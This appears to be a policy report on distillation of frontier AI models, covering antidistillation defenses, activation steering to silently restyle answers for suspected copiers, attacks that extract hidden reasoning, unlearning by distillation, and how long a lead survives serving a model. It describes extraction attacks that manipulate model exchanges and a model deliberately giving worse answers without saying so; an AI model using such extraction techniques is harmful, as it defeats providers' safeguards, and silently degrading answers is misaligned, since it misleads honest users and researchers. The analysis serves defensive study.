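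The students in these comparisons all had 3 billion weights or fewer, and the problems were all mathematical, so the results may not carry over to a frontier model learning to program. They do show that a test of a defense should follow the student through its later training and include a student that never had a teacher. Without that second student, the Qwen result looks as if the defense failed, when the student had little to gain from the answers in the first place.

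### Agreeing on what the copier can do

Tests of the same defense can disagree because they assume different copiers. Libon and colleagues propose that every test should state how many queries the copier can send, how many distinct prompts it has, and what the API lets it do and see, such as whether it can write the beginning of the model's reply or see token probabilities.

The first two differ because a copier may ask the same question several times. The original test of antidistillation sampling allowed 5,231 queries for 5,231 prompts, so the copier could try each prompt only once. Libon and colleagues kept the prompts and models the same and varied only the number of queries and whether the copier could write the start of a reply. They found that these small changes could reverse the conclusion about whether the defense works. In neighboring fields, defenses against doctored images and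 jailbreaks have also repeatedly failed when other researchers designed attacks specifically to break them.

They worry most about officials and lawyers who may rely on a defense without knowing what it was tested against. But their three items leave out what the copier does after distillation, because they don't count any work on the copier's own computers. Javaheri's results suggest that a test should specify this later work too.

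Javaheri and colleagues doubt that changes to single answers can ever be enough. A mathematician who asks for a proof wants all the steps, and so does a copier, so a defender can't distinguish them from a single request but might from a set of related ones. They therefore recommend defenses that work on whole batches of queries. These could also catch copiers who use a model to grade a student model's work, which changing reasoning traces wouldn't prevent. But existing defenses of this sort seem to recognize campaigns only afterward. Linked random numbers partly solve this problem because they affect a copier's whole collection of answers without anyone having to identify the copier.

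They make an exception for individual subjects. Anthropic's refusal to let Claude Fable 5 answer cybersecurity questions reportedly frustrated Zhipu's attempt to copy the model's hacking skills. Refusals also hurt honest security researchers, but they may be worth it in a field that dangerous.

### Worse answers for suspected copiers

Many of these drawbacks would shrink if only copiers received the altered answers. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (Ngo and Chattopadhyay, November 2026) proposes a defense of this kind. When a detector flags a request, the provider changes the style of the answer while trying to keep it correct. The model may use dense jargon, digress into an irrelevant problem, or follow a wrong path before correcting itself. The provider varies the style between requests so that the copier cannot easily filter it out.

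The provider makes the change inside the model. It collects ordinary and restyled answers to the same prompts, and takes the average difference between the model's internal numbers in the two cases. That gives a direction, $\hat{v}$, which points toward the new style. As the model writes, the provider adjusts the internal numbers $x$ at one layer:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \alpha\,\lVert x\rVert\,\hat{v}$$

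Here α sets the strength of the push, and multiplying by the size of $x$ keeps the push proportional to $x$. The method needs no second model and adds little computation. Ngo and Chattopadhyay report that it consistently made students from several model families learn less, while the teacher's answers stayed largely correct.

Ngo and Chattopadhyay target style because earlier research suggests that small students gain largely by copying how a teacher lays out its reasoning. This is hard to reconcile with Jiang's finding that rewording gave no protection. Perhaps a paraphrase still gives the student a clear, consistent pattern to imitate, while constant digressions do not. Good reasoning traces also contain false starts followed by corrections, so a stronger student might learn something useful from that style. The larger gap is that Ngo and Chattopadhyay assume the detector's accuracy and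 do not test it.

The September advisory recommends much the same approach. According to Defense One (2026), "targeted response changes" are one of its three main steps. Help Net Security's summary lists several ways providers can respond to suspected campaigns: they can vary their answers, limit the depth of reasoning, reach correct conclusions by different routes, or quietly send the requests to a weaker model. Once they have confirmed that an account is distilling, they can alter its answers without saying so. The agencies also suggest differential privacy, which adds controlled noise to a model's outputs, though they concede it can make the model less accurate. Differential privacy seems a poor fit, because it normally hides individual records while preserving the general patterns that a student model needs.

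Some of these methods are already in use. Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs* reports that Claude Fable 5 is deliberately unhelpful when it detects an attempt at distillation. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claims, on early evidence, that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90% to 99%. This is the company's own estimate, and it measures the data collected rather than what the student models learned. A cut of that size would leave about 1.5 million to 15 million of the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, still more than the number of examples used to train the models distilled from R1. It would hurt a copier far more if the goal were a model that could handle long programming sessions in many languages.

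Ngo and Chattopadhyay argue that a banned copier knows to open a new account, while one that is secretly given altered answers keeps paying for bad data until it has trained a student model on it. But the NSA, CISA and FBI say that the Chinese companies already run "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" to detect such countermeasures. Honest customers have no reason to run such checks, so they are more likely to be fooled.

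The number of honest customers affected depends on the detector. In the earlier example of a million accounts, the test wrongly flagged 9,999 honest customers. If the provider made its answers to them 20% less accurate, the average loss across all honest customers would be 0.2%, but those 9,999 would bear all of it. An engineer among them might rely on a calculation from a weaker model while paying for the best one. The harm would be much smaller if the provider changed only the style of the answers, and much greater if it planted errors.

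Changing answers silently also makes it harder for a provider to notice its own mistakes. Customers who lose their accounts complain, but those who get worse answers may conclude that the model is poor and leave. A provider could limit the damage by making silent changes only when it has strong evidence against an account, as with bans.

Outside testers of AI safety can be mistaken for copiers because, like copiers, they often send thousands of similar prompts. The agencies advise providers to tell safety researchers and third-party evaluators when they change a model's answers, but this helps only the researchers the provider knows about. A university group that bought ordinary access could publish findings about a weakened model without learning that it was weakened.

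## What a compartmentalized program still protects once it serves its model

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that outsiders had been extracting its models' hidden reasoning since at least early July. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the operators got the reasoning by manipulating their exchanges with the models, without breaking its encryption, compromising a database or reaching stored conversations. Locked data centers and compartments would not have stopped them, so a program that serves its model has to work out which of its secrets the model's answers can reveal.

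### What the copier still lacks

Distillation does not give the copier the weights. Queries have recovered only the last layer of a commercial model, so a copier has to train a student, which will differ from the original. Someone who stole the weights could remove the model's restrictions with a little more training and begin the next round of reinforcement learning where the program stopped, while a copier has to begin that round from the student.

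The program also keeps its training recipe secret. An answer about tax law does not reveal which data the program used, how long it trained the model or which experiments failed. Distilling a model doesn't seem to replace that knowledge. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu, which Anthropic accuses of distilling Claude, still used much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, though the figures may predate the largest distillation campaigns.

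Recipes also leak in other ways. Epoch AI notes that a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. Several laboratories built reasoning models within months of o1. Epoch AI suggests this may resemble the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after someone had shown it was possible. Serving a model likewise shows rivals what is possible, even if compartments hide how the program achieved it.

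Rivals also can't distill a model they can't query, so a program could keep its largest model for its own staff, who might use it to write training data and check other models' work. But if the program distills that model into the one it serves, rivals can distill some of the larger model's ability from the served model.

Hidden reasoning is harder to classify, because providers withhold it but people keep finding ways to extract it. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November 2026, reports an internal test in which automated attackers tried to recover the reasoning behind an earlier answer. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. Their success rate at recovering reasoning from the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards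 Against Unauthorised Attacks*. A copier who made a million attempts at a 0.2% success rate would get 2,000 traces, compared with the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used for R1's students. But these rates are averages from OpenAI's own test, and a real copier would drop the tricks that fail and repeat the ones that work.

The program cannot protect the skills that its model shows to thousands of users every day, such as programming, explaining mathematics, writing reports and using software tools. Customers pay for the model's output, and a student model can learn those skills from it.

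### Skills the program withholds

A program can serve a model and still hold back a particular skill, such as breaking into computer systems. How well this works depends on whether the served model lacks the skill or only refuses to use it. If it only refuses, anyone who gets around the refusal can see the skill and save the answers.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, studied how to permanently remove a skill from a model. They trained a small model, with 100 million weights, on equal amounts of English and Korean text, then fine-tuned it until it did very badly at Korean. This kind of "unlearning" usually hides a skill without removing it, and brief training on Korean text restored the ability. The team then trained a new model, starting from random weights, to match the suppressed model's token probabilities. The new model retained the English ability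 but relearned Korean much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen the language. The result was similar when the team removed multiplication and division and kept addition and subtraction.

The students in this experiment saw the teacher's full token probabilities and still mostly failed to learn the hidden skill, which is encouraging for a program that withholds something. But they started with no knowledge, while a real copier starts from a pre-trained model that may already have some of the missing skill, and can learn more of it elsewhere. So withholding a skill only keeps the copier from getting the program's own contribution to it.

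A program could also use the method to build the model it serves. It would suppress the dangerous skill in its best model, then train a fresh model to imitate that one. Even someone who stole the served model's weights would then find the skill hard to recover. Training a fresh model takes a lot of computing, so Lee and colleagues tried a version that needs less. It partly scrambles the suppressed model's weights and repairs the damage by distillation. At the strongest setting, the suppression was as hard to reverse as if the model had been retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. The method used 60% to 80% as much computing as that retraining, and people had to label only 0.01% of the training data.

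The version that uses less compute did worse on a more realistic test. Lee and colleagues used it to remove hazardous knowledge from Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights. The knowledge became harder to relearn, but the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by about 5% on average. They suspect they repaired the model with too little text, about 0.015% of the amount used in its original training. A frontier model is hundreds of times larger, and the method may work better or worse at that size.

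Korean is also unusually easy to separate from English. Many dangerous skills overlap with ordinary ones, and OpenAI warns that a student trained on many harmless answers may still gain abilities useful to attackers. A program therefore can't assume a skill is protected because the served model never demonstrates it.

### The size of what leaves

The size of the file makes model weights somewhat easier to protect. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it required two people to authorize access to the weights and began limiting how fast data could leave the computers that held them. Anthropic hopes eventually to set the limit so low that a thief would struggle to finish copying the file before someone noticed, even after breaking into most of the company's systems.

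A model with a trillion weights takes up about one terabyte at one byte per weight. Lambert estimated that the campaigns Anthropic reported in February involved 150 to 400 billion tokens, which is 0.6 to 1.6 terabytes at roughly four bytes per token. Copiers can therefore collect about as much data as someone stealing the weights would, without running into the limit.

They can do this because the data leaves in small pieces, to many places, over weeks. At 10,000 tokens per exchange, the accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba in June each received an average of about one megabyte a day, which is less than many phone photos. A smaller campaign might not stand out even if all its data went to one address. The 4 billion tokens that Epoch AI estimated for R1's students take up about 16 gigabytes, one sixtieth of the size of the weights in this example.

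Serving the model also forces the program to let more data out. If 10 million people each receive 5,000 tokens a day, 200 gigabytes of text leave the data centers daily, or a terabyte every five days. The program can still limit each machine to the amount of text it should be producing, which would make stealing the weights slow. But it can't use a volume limit to distinguish answers collected to train a copy of the model from answers to a doctor's questions.

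### Performers who can query the finished model

Distillation could also leak skills between the program's own performers. This is an inference from experiments on student and teacher models, and no one has documented it in a real program.

Suppose one company prepares chemistry data for the program, and another spends two years building practice tasks that teach the model to complete long programming projects. The compartments stop the chemistry company from seeing those tasks. Then the program assembles the model and lets every performer query it, so that each can look for faults in its own part. Engineers at the chemistry company give the model programming projects, save the sessions and use them to fine-tune their employer's commercial model. They never learn how the other company built its tasks and couldn't build the next set. But their model gets better at programming, and the compartment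 was supposed to reserve that advantage for the other company.

Performers would also be unusually good at copying the model. Many would be AI companies with strong starting models and reinforcement-learning systems of their own. They may have better access than the public, because an engineer tracing a fault may need the model's full reasoning or its token probabilities. With token probabilities, a performer could use the program's model to score every token that the performer's own model writes.

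Copying would be easier still if a program gave several companies the same pre-trained model so that each could work on a different stage of its later training. A student that started from that model would already have the teacher's general knowledge and lack only what the later stages added. The two models would also use the same tokens, so their probabilities would be directly comparable. Even subliminal learning would become possible, though so far it has mainly passed on preferences.

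The harm depends on why the program has compartments. If they are meant to protect one company's trade secrets from another, the copying itself defeats their purpose. If they are meant to keep foreign states out, the main danger is that the performer may keep its improved model on less secure computers or sell access to it. A foreign copier could then learn the skill without ever contacting the program.

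The program has a big advantage over a company that serves the public because it knows its performers and has contracts with them. It can forbid them to train on the model's outputs, inspect their work and exclude those that cheat. It could also make performers run their tests on its own computers and take home only the scores. Or it could give each performer an earlier version of the model, from before the other performers' skills were added. But then the chemistry company could not check whether later training in programming had made the model worse at chemistry, because such faults appear only in the assembled model.

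### Four circles of access

Performers, the program's own staff, government agencies and the public might each query the model. The table compares how much text each group would receive in a year and what share a copier would have to save to get 4 billion tokens. The numbers of users and their daily use are invented. The public uses the model every day of the year, and the other groups use it on 250 working days.

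| Group | Users | Tokens per user per day | Tokens per year | Share needed for 4 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program staff | 500 | 50,000 | 6.25 billion | 64% |
| Performers' employees | 5,000 | 50,000 | 62.5 billion | 6.4% |
| Government agencies | 100,000 | 20,000 | 500 billion | 0.8% |
| Public | 10 million | 5,000 | 18 trillion | 0.02% |

A spy on the program's staff would struggle to distill the model by saving other people's conversations, because that would take most of what everyone received. But the spy could get all of it at once by copying the program's central records. The program keeps those records partly to catch people copying the model, but they would also make an excellent distillation data set, so it has to guard them almost as carefully as the weights. A year of the agencies' answers would take up about two terabytes.

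Serving agencies gives many more people access to the model, but the program can check who they are and require them to use government networks. The more likely leaks come from contractors who keep copies of conversations and from hacked office computers. When the model is served to the public, someone copying it needs only one in several thousand of the tokens it produces, and can buy them from people who used the model honestly. Tom's Hardware considers such purchases harder to stop than direct campaigns to copy a model.

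A program can serve each group differently. It could give its staff everything, the agencies the full model without its reasoning, and the public a weaker model. Whether this is worth the trouble depends on how much time the program gains.

### How much lead survives

A simple model can estimate that time. Suppose a program finishes a new AI model today and waits *D* months before serving it. A rival could match it alone in *I* months. Once the model is available, the rival could instead match it by distillation, which takes *T* months, including the time to collect the answers. The rival takes whichever route is faster, so the program's lead is

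$$\text{lead} = \min(I,\; D + T)$$

If the rival needs 10 months alone (*I*) and 4 months to distill (*T*), the program keeps a 4-month lead if it serves the model at once, 7 months if it waits 3, and 10 months if it waits 6. Waiting longer than 6 months doesn't extend the lead, because by then the rival catches up on its own. Delay can add at most *I* − *T*, which is zero if distilling takes as long as working alone.

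This assumes that the rival's own work during the delay does nothing to speed up the later distillation. In reality, the rival would keep improving its models while it waited and would have less left to learn. If the time needed for distillation shrinks in proportion to the progress the rival has already made alone, the lead becomes

$$\text{lead} = D + T\left(1 - \frac{D}{I}\right) \qquad \text{for } D \le I$$

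| Months of delay | Lead in the simple model | Lead if the rival's own progress counts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 months | 4 months |
| 3 | 7 months | 5.8 months |
| 6 | 10 months | 7.6 months |
| 10 | 10 months | 10 months |

In this version, each month of delay adds only 0.6 months to the lead.

The least realistic assumption is that the student fully matches its teacher. The Qwen models distilled from R1 did not match it, and The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which carries the Reuters review of Chinese documents, concludes that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities but can preserve selected skills in smaller systems. The formula therefore works better when applied to one skill at a time. For short programming tasks, *T* may be a few weeks. If distillation can't pass on the ability to run a long research project, the program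 keeps its full 10-month lead in that skill, even if it serves the model on the first day.

How long distillation takes is also uncertain. Epoch AI assumes that a new training run takes about three months, so four months is a reasonable estimate for a rival that collects answers for a month and then trains a new model. Updating an existing model could be much quicker. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) relays a report from anonymous sources that DeepSeek relied heavily on Astra's outputs to train a model called V4.1-Flash 1017. OpenAI began rolling out Astra on September 3, so if "1017" stands for October 17, DeepSeek had at most 44 days. Even if the report is true, the update may have added only some of Astra's skills.

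How long a rival would need without distillation is even harder to estimate. NSA, CISA and FBI say that distillation makes Chinese companies' development timelines "significantly shorter", but don't say by how many months. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, but that lag already reflects any help they got from distillation.

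The formula also leaves out other models that the rival could distill. If a private company releases an equally good model *E* months after the program finishes its own, the rival can distill that one, and the lead becomes the smallest of *I*, *D* + *T* and *E* + *T*. If the company releases its model after 2 months, the lead is at most 6 months, however long the program waits. IBTimes UK's sources say that tighter defenses at Anthropic pushed the Chinese laboratories toward OpenAI, which suggests that copiers do switch models this way.

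The formula may understate the lead because it ignores how the program's staff can use the new model to speed up their own research during the delay. Epoch AI thinks such gains are perhaps noticeable now but not decisive, and expects them to grow within a few years. If they do, the program could widen its lead during the delay, and each month of delay would be worth more than the formula shows.

### What each restriction costs

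Delay is the simplest restriction, and it harms users less than it first appears to, because they can keep working with the previous model. Suppose the program finishes a new model every six months and holds each one back for three months. Its customers would then spend half their time on a model one generation behind the newest. That matters little for most office work, but it could matter a lot to a hospital if the new model is the first one reliable enough to read scans.

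A program could instead serve the model immediately, but only to selected customers. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI has given only a small group of testers the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra. With fewer customers, a program can check each one's identity and watch how each uses the model. But the selection will tend to favor large organizations with good government connections. OpenAI's approach also protects only the abilities it restricts. Paying customers got Astra's ordinary abilities, and those are the abilities that DeepSeek and Moonshot allegedly used.

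The program could also serve a smaller model than its best. Many users would barely notice, if the narrow preference for GPT-5 over GPT-5-mini is a guide. The largest model's weights could then stay in one heavily guarded building, instead of being copied to many places to serve millions of people. Copiers would have only the weaker model to learn from, which would mostly hold back those with the money to train large models. Honest users with the hardest problems would also lose access to the best model, and they would have benefited most from it.

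A program could sell finished products, so that customers never query the model. A drug company might describe a disease and get back ten candidate molecules that the program had already tested, which would reveal very little about how the model found them. This works less well for software, since a student model can learn from finished code alone. The bigger drawback is that the program has to decide in advance what people need, while an API lets an engineer or a teacher find uses that nobody in the program had thought of.

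Query budgets limit how much each user can ask. An agency employee who receives 20,000 tokens every working day gets 5 million a year, so a copier would need the full yearly allowance of 800 employees to collect 4 billion tokens, which would be hard to organize in secret. But a budget protects the program only if the program knows who its users are. A budget this small would also frustrate honest programmers, who would use up the day's allowance in one or two exchanges if those were as long as Lambert assumed for the February campaigns. The program would have to grant exceptions, which a copier would also request.

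### Whether restrictions would change much

Interconnected, a technology newsletter (not Lambert's Interconnects), doubts that delaying or restricting releases would slow Chinese laboratories much. Its author, who visited most of the leading ones in 2026, thinks they distill mainly because they lack good training data. China has no equivalent of Scale AI or Mercor, American companies that pay engineers and consultants to write and grade such data. Independent laboratories such as DeepSeek and Moonshot are therefore short of it, while those inside large technology companies can use data from their parents' other businesses. China could build a data industry much more easily than an advanced chip industry, so the author expects that losing access to American models' answers would set some laboratories back only temporarily.

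Later evidence weakens part of this argument. The author reasoned that Anthropic would have named the large companies' laboratories if it had caught them. Anthropic has since accused Xiaomi, and it attributes more exchanges to Alibaba than to any other company. Either companies with plenty of data can still want to distill, or Alibaba's data is less useful than the author supposed.

The larger claim, that the setback would be temporary, is compatible with restricting access, because a lead is temporary by definition. In the formula's terms, the author thinks *I* is not much larger than *T*, or soon won't be. If a rival needs 6 months alone and 4 months to distill, delay adds at most 2 months to the lead, and a program might reasonably decide that 2 months aren't worth restricting access for. American agencies evidently believe the difference between *I* and *T* is larger. Neither side has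 published an estimate of it.

A program could hardly count on keeping a rival behind by letting some distillation happen. Interconnected also suggests that this might work, because a student can never be more capable than its teacher, but students have passed their teachers in experiments, and the author concedes that the best laboratories can outgrow a teacher. A rival might still come to rely on copying and neglect its own research, as some Chinese researchers have warned.

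Withholding a model also weakens security, because the skills that let an attacker break into a system help its owner find the weak points first. With the earlier numbers, if the program serves its model after *D* months, the rival matches it after 10 months or *D* + 4, whichever comes first. Waiting up to 6 months still gives customers 4 months to repair their software before the rival has anything as good. Waiting 8 months leaves them 2 months, and waiting 10 leaves none. A program could avoid this by giving the model to selected defenders at once and to everyone else after 6 months. The defenders would then have up to 10 months, provided that none of them leaked enough answers for a rival to learn from.
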